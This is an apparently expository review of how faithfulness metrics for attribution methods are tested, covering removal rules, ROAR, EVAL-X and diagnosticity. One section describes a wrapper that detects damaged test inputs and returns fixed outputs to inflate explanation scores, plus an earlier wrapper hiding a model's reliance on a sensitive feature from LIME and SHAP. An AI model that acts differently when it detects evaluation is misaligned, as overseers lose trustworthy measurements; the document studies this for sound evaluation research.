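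A corollary extends both propositions to insertion. The proposition about zeros is correct, because all four methods rank the features of a linear model by *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The proposition about noise has the wrong sign as printed. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output on average. In the example above, adding noise to *a* first gives average outputs of 8, 9.5 and 10, while adding it to *b* first gives 8, 8.5 and 10. Starting with *b* gives the lower curve, so the gradient's order, which starts with *a*, is the worse of the two.

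The proof by Picard and colleagues contains a slip. It minimises a sum in which the features disturbed earliest get the largest multipliers. That sum is smallest when the smallest weights come first, but they conclude that the largest should. When features are set to zero instead, the corresponding sum is the amount removed from the output, so it should be maximised.

The proposition becomes true if the noise lowers values on average, for instance if it lies between −1 and 0, because it then works like the rule that subtracts 1. If the noise averages zero, the expected output never changes and every order ties. The broader conclusion still holds, since the subtraction rule shows that different rules favour different methods. But the proposition doesn't describe the noise in Picard and colleagues' experiments, which replaces pixel values instead of adding to them. For a linear model, replacement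 by noise that averages 0.5 favours the order given by *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − 0.5), which can differ from both the gradient and gradient × input.

### Three text methods, three winners

For a deep network no such formula exists, because the effect of altering one word depends on the others. Ju and colleagues therefore tested the idea by experiment. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews from SST-2 as positive or negative, and compared three attribution methods that remove words differently:

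- Leave-one-out, the text version of occlusion, deletes the word.
- Marg replaces the word with alternatives that BERT considers likely in that position, weighted by how likely they are.
- HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing all the *other* words with a padding token, a meaningless filler, and measuring how firmly the model still holds its prediction.

They then scored all three methods under removal rules that resemble each of them.

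| Test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete top words, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Delete top words, area under curve (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replace top words with likely ones, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace top words with likely ones, area under curve (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
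| Pad unimportant words, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |
| Pad unimportant words, area under curve (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

Each method comes first under the removal rule most like its own. The comparison between leave-one-out and Marg isolates this effect best, because only the replacement changes and the winner changes with it, although Marg's lead on AOPC is just 0.013. HEDGE's win is harder to attribute to the filler, because the padding tests also remove the unimportant words instead of the important ones, which makes them closer to tests of sufficiency than of comprehensiveness. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset.

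Researchers don't always choose the test on which their method scores best. The paper that introduced HEDGE used AOPC with deleted words, but HEDGE comes last on that score in this comparison. The Marg paper used likely replacements and the area under the curve, and Marg wins on that test. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use removal scores to compare attribution methods, because there is no basis for calling any one removal rule the faithful one.

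### The search for a neutral rule

Picard and colleagues looked for a rule that removes a feature and nothing else. They tested eleven candidates, including black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequency components, on a ResNet50 image classifier with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The methods' deletion rankings changed greatly from rule to rule, and they were equally unstable for a vision transformer, which has a different architecture.

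The insertion ranking for ResNet50 was much steadier, but Picard and colleagues don't think this makes insertion more reliable. They measured how far each altered image lay from its nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated on images that were far out of distribution, whereas 80% of the deletion score accumulated on images still fairly close to the training data. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of filler, so methods score well if the first few pixels they restore bring the network's representation back toward normal. The same methods may do this with any filler, which would explain the stable ranking, but the distances only show which images the score comes from. On the vision transformer, the insertion ranking depended more on the removal rule.

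Picard and colleagues want a rule that removes the information in a region and keeps the image in distribution. None of the existing rules did both. The more a rule lowered the network's output scores, the further it pushed the image from the training data. Most of the fillers used to replace a region weren't uninformative either, since ResNet50 assigned classes with high confidence to images made up entirely of filler. A network processes a grey square, which people see as a gap, like any other pattern. Wang and Wang likewise argue that there is no theoretical justification for treating any filler as truly uninformative. Researchers who ablate components inside a model face the same choice between zeros, averages and values copied from elsewhere.

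When removed pixels are replaced with a strange filler, a method can score well because of the shape of its explanation. Wang and Wang compared Grad-CAM, which highlights large connected regions, with a random choice of pixels on the VGG16 classifier. At first, random masking lowered the predicted class's score faster, so it would have been the better explanation by a deletion test. They suspected that masking scattered pixels damages an image more than masking a single block of the same size. To check, they masked a random subset of the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This worked better than either Grad-CAM or purely random masking, which suggests that location and scatter both matter. Gradient saliency, which also highlights scattered pixels, beat Grad-CAM on this test too.

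Generative models seem to offer a solution because they can fill a gap with realistic content. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) tested a diffusion model, which fills removed patches with content that plausibly fits the rest of the picture. Of the five removal rules tested, it damaged the prediction least when patches were removed at random. Its effect was also close to that of a vision transformer that skips the missing patches altogether, which is some evidence that the generated content itself had little effect on the prediction.

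Picard and colleagues object that realistic filler may put the evidence back. Their example is the well-known classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation highlights the snow, so the test removes it, and the diffusion model paints new snow based on what remains. The prediction doesn't change, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. If an unfaithful explanation highlights the dog, the diffusion model may paint snow over the dog too. The method therefore works only if the classifier relies on the object and not the background, which is one of the things an explanation is supposed to reveal.

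How much a removal rule disrupts a model also depends on how the model was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two networks with the same ResNet50 architecture. The one trained on heavily altered images still recognised objects when large parts were painted over in a flat colour, while the other quickly failed. Retraining a model on altered inputs before testing an explanation is based on the same idea.

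### Combining the two deletion orders

Blücher and colleagues propose running the deletion test twice, once removing the most important features first and once the least important first, to make the ranking depend less on the removal rule. They call the area between the two curves the symmetric relevance gain. With a single removal rule, this area equals the insertion area minus the deletion area.

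Combining the two deletion orders corrects for how harsh a rule is. Let *R* be the area under the curve of the model's score, which lies between 0 and 1, when features are removed in random order. A harsh rule makes *R* small because removing features in any order quickly ruins the prediction. Deleting the most important features first can improve on random order by at most *R*, so a small *R* makes it hard to tell good methods from bad ones. Deleting the least important first can improve on random order by up to 1 − *R*, so the two maxima always add up to 1.

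A test on 100 ImageNet photographs used 40 set-ups, combining five removal rules, four patch sizes and two networks. Deleting the most important features first produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and deleting the least important first produced 23. In one pair of set-ups, integrated gradients fell from first to last among three methods when removed features were filled in by diffusion instead of with patches from random training images. The combined score reduced the number of rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were about neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

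That improves consistency, but the combined score doesn't remove the underlying problem. In the linear example, when the rule sets features to zero, adding up the outputs along each curve gives gradient × input a combined score of +2 and gradient saliency −2. When the rule subtracts 1 instead, the two scores swap. Correcting for harshness can't prevent this reversal because harshness doesn't cause it.

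Blücher and colleagues' own results also show that a method tends to get a better combined score when its removal rule matches the test's. They computed Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates, with each of four removal rules and tested each version under all four. The matching version won three of the four tests and lost the other by only 0.0015. The version that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels came first in the test that used the same filler, scoring 0.47 against 0.40 for the version that used the dataset's average colour. It came last in the other three tests.

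Blücher and colleagues find these numbers reassuring, because even 0.40 beat every other kind of method. The next best was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, at 0.35. This shows that a matching filler isn't the only reason Shapley values lead. But using a different filler removes only one of the assumptions that Shapley values share with the test. Both still replace patches of the image and measure the output, which LRP doesn't do.

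Picard and colleagues tried the combined score on 12 attribution methods with ten removal rules and found it as unstable as deletion or insertion alone. They think their result differs from Blücher and colleagues' because none of the rules Blücher and colleagues chose removes much information. The disagreement is partly about which rules are reasonable. Seven rankings out of 40 set-ups is good evidence of stability within one family of rules, but a method's rank may still change under a rule from outside that family.

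### A filler made for each model

Picard and colleagues found that an image that looks empty to a person can still contain features a network responds to, so they generate a separate filler for each network. They use feature visualisation to adjust an image until activity in the layer just before the output is zero. To keep the image from becoming too unnatural, they fix the strength of each frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases, which determine where edges and shapes fall. The resulting fillers look very different for different networks.

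This filler balanced removing information and staying in distribution better than the eleven others did. Part of that success follows from how it was constructed. Picard and colleagues measure removed information by the fall in the network's output scores, and the output layer receives no information when its input is zero. They also note that zero activity alone limits the distance to the nearest training image. They don't report a more independent test, which would check whether using the filler ranks attribution methods correctly on a model whose important features are known. They acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best possible image.

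The linear example also shows that a model-specific filler still favours methods that measure importance relative to its replacement values *r*ᵢ. These values may be a better choice than black, but the argument for them has to rest on something other than the score.

### Equal amounts of removed text

In language models, the test can differ between two methods even when the filler is the same. Some recent metrics keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, rather than applying a hard cutoff. They set the internal vectors of the other words to zero. A method with generally high scores therefore keeps more of the text, which makes it easier to preserve the model's output.

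Xin Huang and Antoni Chan document the effect in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random attribution scores kept 80 words on average and reached 0.132 on the sufficiency version of the metric, where higher is better. Six established methods kept 8 to 21 words and reached 0.032 to 0.089. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, came first with 0.138, but it kept 62 words.

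Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a set target. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The first method keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 1.07. With a target average of 0.5, α is 0.5 for the second method, so its scores become their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The two methods now get the same test result, as they should, since they differed only in scale. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

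After this correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency for both language models in the study. On comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other, and for one model they had the best result of all on SST-2. Huang and Chan observe that most methods outperform random scores only when the target is above one half. They can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the model needs more context. The correction controls how much text is removed but doesn't change the filler, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed vectors may not resemble anything in natural text. They also say that Grad-ELLM, which has the best average comprehensiveness, suits this kind of test better than it suits insertion and deletion.

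### Choosing the settings to get a result

These choices let a researcher influence which method wins, and Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) set out to measure how much in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They computed a deletion score, where lower is better, for three methods on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Gradient saliency came first with 20.23 and LRP last with 25.19 when uniform noise replaced the pixels. With blur instead, LRP came first with 19.31, ahead of saliency at 22.96. Both replacements are common in published work, so neither choice would look suspicious.

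They then searched 18 combinations of settings (three fillers, three patch sizes, and attribution scores normalised or not) for one that favoured a chosen method over the other two. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make LRP, saliency or a version of SHAP win. On handwritten digits, they could make two of the three win. On pictures of clothing and on ImageNet, saliency stayed first whichever method they tried to favour, although on ImageNet its lead over SHAP shrank to 74.21 against 74.66.

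The ImageNet result may understate how much the ranking can be manipulated. The search looked for large differences in raw scores rather than changes in rank. Saliency has the worst average rank on ImageNet across all the settings, so it must have lost to another method in many combinations that the search missed. The experiment also used only 100 ImageNet photographs.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose reporting each method's average rank over every reasonable combination of settings, which makes it much harder to present one lucky combination as the result. Over all four datasets, on a scale where 0 is best, LRP averaged 0.29, SHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. But the standard deviations for SHAP and saliency were about 0.3, so the averages hide large reversals in the ranking. Somebody also has to decide which settings are reasonable, and they warn that a badly chosen set could make manipulation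 easier. If most of the fillers in the chosen set resemble the one a method uses, the average will still favour that method.

The same question applies to Ra-NEM, which Møller and colleagues trained on the insertion score under three removal rules. They argue that using three different rules makes the method robust and that its results generalise. For the ConvNeXt classifier, they report the insertion area minus the deletion area under each rule.

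| Removal rule in the test | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, so no single one of these rules is responsible for Ra-NEM's lead. The size of its lead over RISE does depend on the rule, falling from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM was trained on all three rules, so the table can't show how it would do with a filler it wasn't trained on, such as shuffled pixels or one of Picard and colleagues' generated images.

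Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several metrics and to report where the results conflict. For removal scores, this would mean naming the removal rule beside every score and including at least one rule that none of the competing methods uses. Choosing the rules before computing any scores would also keep researchers from tuning them to the results, but a rule chosen in advance could still favour the methods that share it.

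## Repairs to the removal scores, and tests of the scores themselves

Researchers who treat a removal score as evidence of faithfulness assume that a model's behaviour on damaged inputs shows how it handles intact ones, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised a model's comprehensiveness scores close to the maximum without changing its predictions on real text, so the two kinds of behaviour can have very little in common.

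### A model that detects the test

Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around an ordinary text classifier. A review that has lost its most important words, or that consists only of those words, looks different from a normal review, so another network can learn to tell them apart. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each training text, take the explanation (the 10% of words with the highest attribution scores) and make two damaged copies, one with only those words and one with everything else.
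2. Train a detector to label texts as intact, explanation-only or explanation-removed. For a damaged copy, the detector must also name the class that the classifier predicts for the intact text.
3. At test time, run the detector on every input before anything else. If the input is intact, return the classifier's normal output.
4. If the input is explanation-only, return 100% confidence in the named class. If it is explanation-removed, return 0%.

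Suppose the classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 once the words in the explanation are removed. Comprehensiveness is the drop, 0.3. The wrapper returns 0 for the review with those words removed, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the maximum, because confidence can't fall by more than its starting value. The table shows the results for a dataset of film reviews.

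| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, normal model (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, wrapped model | Sufficiency, normal model (lower is better) | Sufficiency, wrapped model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Random words in the wrapped model score far higher on comprehensiveness than any real method in the normal one. Sufficiency changed less because it had less room to improve, since the normal model already had 86% confidence on average when it saw only the explanation. Hsia and colleagues print the same figures for random words on a second dataset, so one of the two rows may be a copying error, but the effect also appears on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, where comprehensiveness for random words rose from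 0.04 to 0.91.

The claim that nothing else changes needs two small qualifications. On two of the five datasets, the wrapped model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector mistook some intact texts for damaged ones. Rerunning LIME on the wrapped model could also produce different explanations, because LIME runs the model on masked copies of the text, whereas attention weights come from a single pass over the intact text.

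The scores still support the narrow claim that deleting the words lowers the wrapped model's confidence, and researchers usually compare explanation methods on one fixed, unwrapped model. But the experiment proves that a model's behaviour on damaged text can vary freely while its behaviour on real text stays the same. An ordinary network contains no detector, but it hasn't learned how to respond to damaged text either. Explanation methods have the same weakness. Hsia and colleagues describe an earlier wrapper that hid a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

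### Retraining after each removal

The best-known repair is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) motivated it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information, so most of the original drop came from their unfamiliar look.

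ROAR therefore removes pixels from the training images as well as the test images. For each attribution method, the researchers replace the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that the method ranks highest in every image, train five networks from scratch on each modified dataset, and measure their accuracy. If the method is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

Hooker and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones on top, and removed them from the top down. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features, 75% of the total.

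On photographs, gradient saliency, integrated gradients and a third common method did worse than choosing pixels at random at every level of removal. They did no better than a filter that detects edges without using the model. Squaring the attribution scores, which discards their sign, raised the three methods slightly above random. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better than random.

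Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the explanations. The repair adds the assumption that what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels shows what the old network used. That assumption fails when the data are redundant. Suppose every positive review in a dataset contains both "great" and "superb", and the model relies only on "great". A correct explanation names "great", but after the evaluator deletes that word everywhere, the new network learns to use "superb". Accuracy doesn't change, so the explanation looks useless. An explanation that wrongly adds "superb" gets a better score.

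Hooker and colleagues expect to detect redundancy from a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy of the information is removed. That drop would show that the dataset contains duplicate information, but not which copy the original model had used. They also say that if a model explicitly ignores some features, the evaluator should mask them before retraining, because a new network might start using them. They don't think deep networks raise this problem, but a deep network can ignore "superb" just as completely without the evaluator knowing.

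If accuracy does fall after retraining, Hooker and colleagues consider it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, dispute this inference. They rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal without access to its source can't add information about that source. Blurring an attribution map without looking at the model or the image therefore can't add information about the model, so a valid test of faithfulness shouldn't systematically reward it.

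The first counterexample has two features, each a fair coin flip, and a label equal to the first coin. If the model relies on the second coin, a correct attribution method ranks that coin highest. ROAR then removes it, and the new network still predicts the label perfectly from the first coin. A fixed map that always ranks the first coin highest contains no information about the model, but it scores better because removing that coin reduces accuracy to chance. The example is artificial, since a model that relied on the second coin would be useless at its task, but it refutes any general guarantee that ROAR scores correct attributions above uninformative ones.

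The experiments are more persuasive. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, without using any knowledge of the model. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels removed and 28% with the rectangle removed. With 90% of each image removed, the accuracies were 62% and 5%. A network can partly fill scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but not a large hole.

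Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps, which makes the removed pixels clump together. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, blurring with a Gaussian filter improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It improved the score in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to keep the shape of the removed region from revealing the class. Many of the improvements were small, but before any blurring, the smoothness of a method's maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and removal level.

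The shape of the maps may also explain some of the advantage that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared had in Hooker and colleagues' tests. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed more widely scattered pixels. Retraining reversed the bias that Wang and Wang found in ordinary deletion tests, where scattered masks did more damage than connected ones. Song and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon ROAR, but they recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores. A fairer control would remove random regions as clumped as those the tested method removes, instead of random pixels.

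### Training the model on damaged inputs

ROAR also can't assess a single explanation, because it needs a whole dataset of them. Hase and colleagues wanted to keep the usual test on one model and one input, and they disagree with Hooker and colleagues about what is wrong with it. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop in confidence, because the evaluator changed nothing else. Their objection is that the size of the drop depends on things that people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

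Their example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To test the word "great", the evaluator replaces it with a mask token. Every masked input is then the same single token, which never appeared in training, so the model's response to it depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. Two training runs could produce models that classify every real word identically but give the mask token different probabilities of being positive, such as 0.3 and 0.8. A word that both models give a probability of 0.95 would then have a comprehensiveness of 0.65 for the first model and 0.15 for the second.

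Hase and colleagues therefore add a damaged copy of every text to the training data, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words. With this repair, unlike with ROAR, the test uses the same model that makes the predictions.

However, this repair requires training the model this way from the start, so it can't validate an explanation of a model already in use. It also assumes that random deletions prepare a model for a test that deletes the words with the highest attribution scores. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the influence of the random seed disappears entirely. Hsia and colleagues object more fundamentally that making damaged inputs familiar to a model gives no positive reason to think its behaviour on them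 explains its behaviour on whole documents. A model that has learned to guess well from the word "superb" alone may still rely on "great" when both words are present.

### A separate evaluator

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed the evaluator EVAL-X for a different kind of system, in which one network selects a few words as the explanation and another predicts the label from those words alone. If the two networks are trained together, they can develop a code. For example, the selector might pick a full stop whenever a review is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The predictor then gets every label right from a punctuation mark, even though the mark is not evidence for the label.

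EVAL-X is a third network that learns from randomly masked texts with their true labels, so it doesn't learn the selector's code. Given only a comma, it should do little better than guessing. If EVAL-X is much less accurate than the original system at recovering the label from the selected words, this suggests that the selector is encoding its answer in its choice of words.

EVAL-X uses one network in place of a separate model for every possible subset of the input. Jethani and colleagues tested this substitution on artificial data with 11 features by training all 2,048 separate models. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than the full collection but preserved the overall pattern of results across explanation methods. This is good evidence that EVAL-X estimates what it should, at least with so few features.

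Hsia and colleagues defeated EVAL-X with two better codes. One needs only a table of how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. After the classifier has made its prediction, the code selects the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted class. EVAL-X was 61.5% accurate with one such word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred, against 92.5% for the classifier. Hsia and colleagues counted a fall of more than 10% as detection, so the code was detected with one word but narrowly avoided detection with ten. The other code can avoid detection with one word if its designer has access to EVAL-X, because it tries the words in the review until EVAL-X returns the desired label.

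Whether this refutes EVAL-X depends on the claim being tested. Words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, so the evaluator correctly treats them as evidence. But the words come from a frequency table and the classifier's final answer, so they would be the same for any classifier that gave that answer. EVAL-X adds the assumption that good evidence for the label is the evidence the model used. Hase and colleagues also point out that a score from a separate evaluator may not reflect faithfulness to the model that does the task.

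### Scoring the scores

With so many metrics available, researchers have begun to test the metrics themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) starts with four explanations of one model's prediction for the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The LIME explanation ranked first on one metric (the share of words deleted before the prediction flips) and last on sufficiency, while the occlusion explanation did the reverse.

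They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. If *u* ≻ *v* means that *u* is more faithful than *v*, and *u* ≻_F *v* means that metric *F* gives *u* the better score, then

*D*(*F*) = P(*u* ≻_F *v* | *u* ≻ *v*)

Estimating *D* requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful, but researchers need a metric because they don't know which one is. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox. To avoid it, they pair an explanation from a real attribution method with one that gives every word a random score. They argue that the real one is very likely to be more faithful because the model was used to produce it. They also prove that if this is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the estimate is off by at most ε, but they don't measure ε. If it were 0.1, an estimate of 0.77 would be compatible with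 a true *D* anywhere from 0.67 to 0.87.

The table gives averages over three text datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each dataset and network.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Correlation of attribution with confidence as words return | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Share of words deleted before a flip | 67.6% | 64.0% |
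| Correlation of attribution with the effect of deleting each word | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Class flips when top word goes | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little compute. The very low score in the last row is mostly due to ties. Deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually score zero, and the calculation counts a tie as a failure.

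This test of the metrics is itself partly circular. Each real explanation came from one of six procedures, picked at random, and two of the six, LIME and occlusion, delete words. So about a third of the pairs test whether a removal-based explanation gets a better removal score than a random one, which it should whether or not either is faithful.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, ran a similar test with five attribution methods, none of which deletes words. The diagnosticity was only 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. The contrast is consistent with circularity but doesn't prove it, because the tests also differed in other ways. In particular, Zhao and Aletras set the drop to zero whenever confidence rose, which creates more ties. They were testing another repair, which zeroes a random part of each word's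 internal vector, in proportion to its attribution score, instead of deleting whole words. This raised the diagnosticity to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and 0.462 for sufficiency. The improvement is evidence for the repair, as they say, but even the higher figure is barely above one half.

Random scores are also easy to beat. On film reviews, a score that merely counted emotional words would probably do so, and so would Hsia and colleagues' frequency table. But in practice, researchers want to choose between two methods that both respond to the model, such as LIME and integrated gradients.

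Diagnosticity also depends on Chan and colleagues' assumption that gradient saliency and integrated gradients are more faithful than random scores. ROAR appears to refute this, since Hooker and colleagues found that both do worse than random. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because one experiment used text and the other used images. But if the same conflict arose for a single model, we would have to conclude either that many of Chan and colleagues' pairs were the wrong way round or that ROAR had failed the diagnosticity test.

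### Making the faithful explanation by editing the model

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) propose a better way to obtain the pairs, which they call causal diagnosticity. They test metrics for explanations that language models give in words, not removal scores for attribution methods, but the problem is the same. They edit one model in two ways so that both versions give the same answer for different reasons. When asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one version should say no because it has learned that Berlin is, and the other because it has learned that London is. The Berlin explanation is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. Both explanations are fluent and equally false about the world, so a metric can't separate them by fluency or factual accuracy.

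Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks in this way. In the counting task, for example, a model counts the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". An edited model that classes countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture still answers two. In most experiments, they made the edit by stating the new fact in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves.

Four of the metrics alter a model's written reasoning. If the reasoning mattered, cutting it short, replacing it with dots or inserting a mistake should change the model's confidence in its answer, while paraphrasing it should not. The fifth, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to test whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same input words. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for two language models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion).

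| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut reasoning short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
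| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

No metric was reliably better than chance. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight cases, though never by much. On the multi-step questions, no metric was significantly above 0.5. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave the best result on fact-checking for one model and the worst for the other. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cut-off reasoning may be out-of-distribution, the same problem ROAR was meant to solve for images.

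Ties also matter here. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, not how much confidence moved, the score for the dots on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Much of the gap between metrics therefore comes from how finely they measure.

The design still depends on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the probabilities each edited model assigned to the two explanations, on the premise that the faithful one should be more probable. The faithful explanation was nearly always more probable on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogy task, perhaps because the edits contradicted very well-known facts about capital cities. The highest figure in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.939, comes from the analogy task, so it may show that the metric agrees with wrong labels.

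Zaman and Srivastava got similar results when they edited the models' weights instead of the prompt, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the two sets of scores. But those correlations cover all the metrics in the study, including two that score close to zero under every condition, and such outliers produce a high correlation even if the order of the other metrics changes. They report that the relative rankings shifted.

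So the regress doesn't quite end. Researchers use the metric to test the explanation, the pairs to test the metric, and the probability check to test the pairs, and that last check assumes that a model assigns higher probability to its own reasons. But editing improves on Chan and colleagues' pairs, where the only grounds for the labels are a general belief that attribution methods work. With an edited model, researchers caused the difference in reasoning themselves, and they can check whether the edit took hold without using a faithfulness metric, for instance by asking other questions whose answers depend on the new fact. Zaman and Srivastava mention such checks but considered them too laborious for their tasks. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that future work use a simple model, such as a linear regression, whose formula supplies the faithful explanation.

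### Whether one metric can be the right one

Every test of this kind assumes that one of two explanations is simply more faithful than the other. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the question of which is more faithful often has no answer until someone specifies what the explanation claims. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the metrics rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent.

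All three reversals occur in one example with four features. The model's score is 20 with every feature present, and deleting one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Infidelity here is the average squared error in predicting those four drops. The other two metrics use only the two features with the highest attribution scores.

| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
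| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The first perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but the model's score is only 1 when just the explanation's top two features remain. All three numbers are exact, with no measurement error.

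To locate such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues write each of eight metrics as a "faithfulness functional" with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgments. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, use the same drop in score and differ only in their altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics share an idea of faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour but specify it in different ways. Developers should then ask which version suits the use of the explanation.

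Shanklin and colleagues show that metrics based on outputs share a standard, but this result depends partly on their framework's rules, which select metrics by that same standard. A metric qualifies only if it judges explanations by the model's output on the original and altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR because it changes the model, and the rules would also exclude Zhang and McMillan's measure of whether a partial image activates the same internal channels as the whole one. Someone who believes that a faithful explanation must describe the internal computation disagrees about what faithfulness means, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that this would be a deeper kind of dispute.

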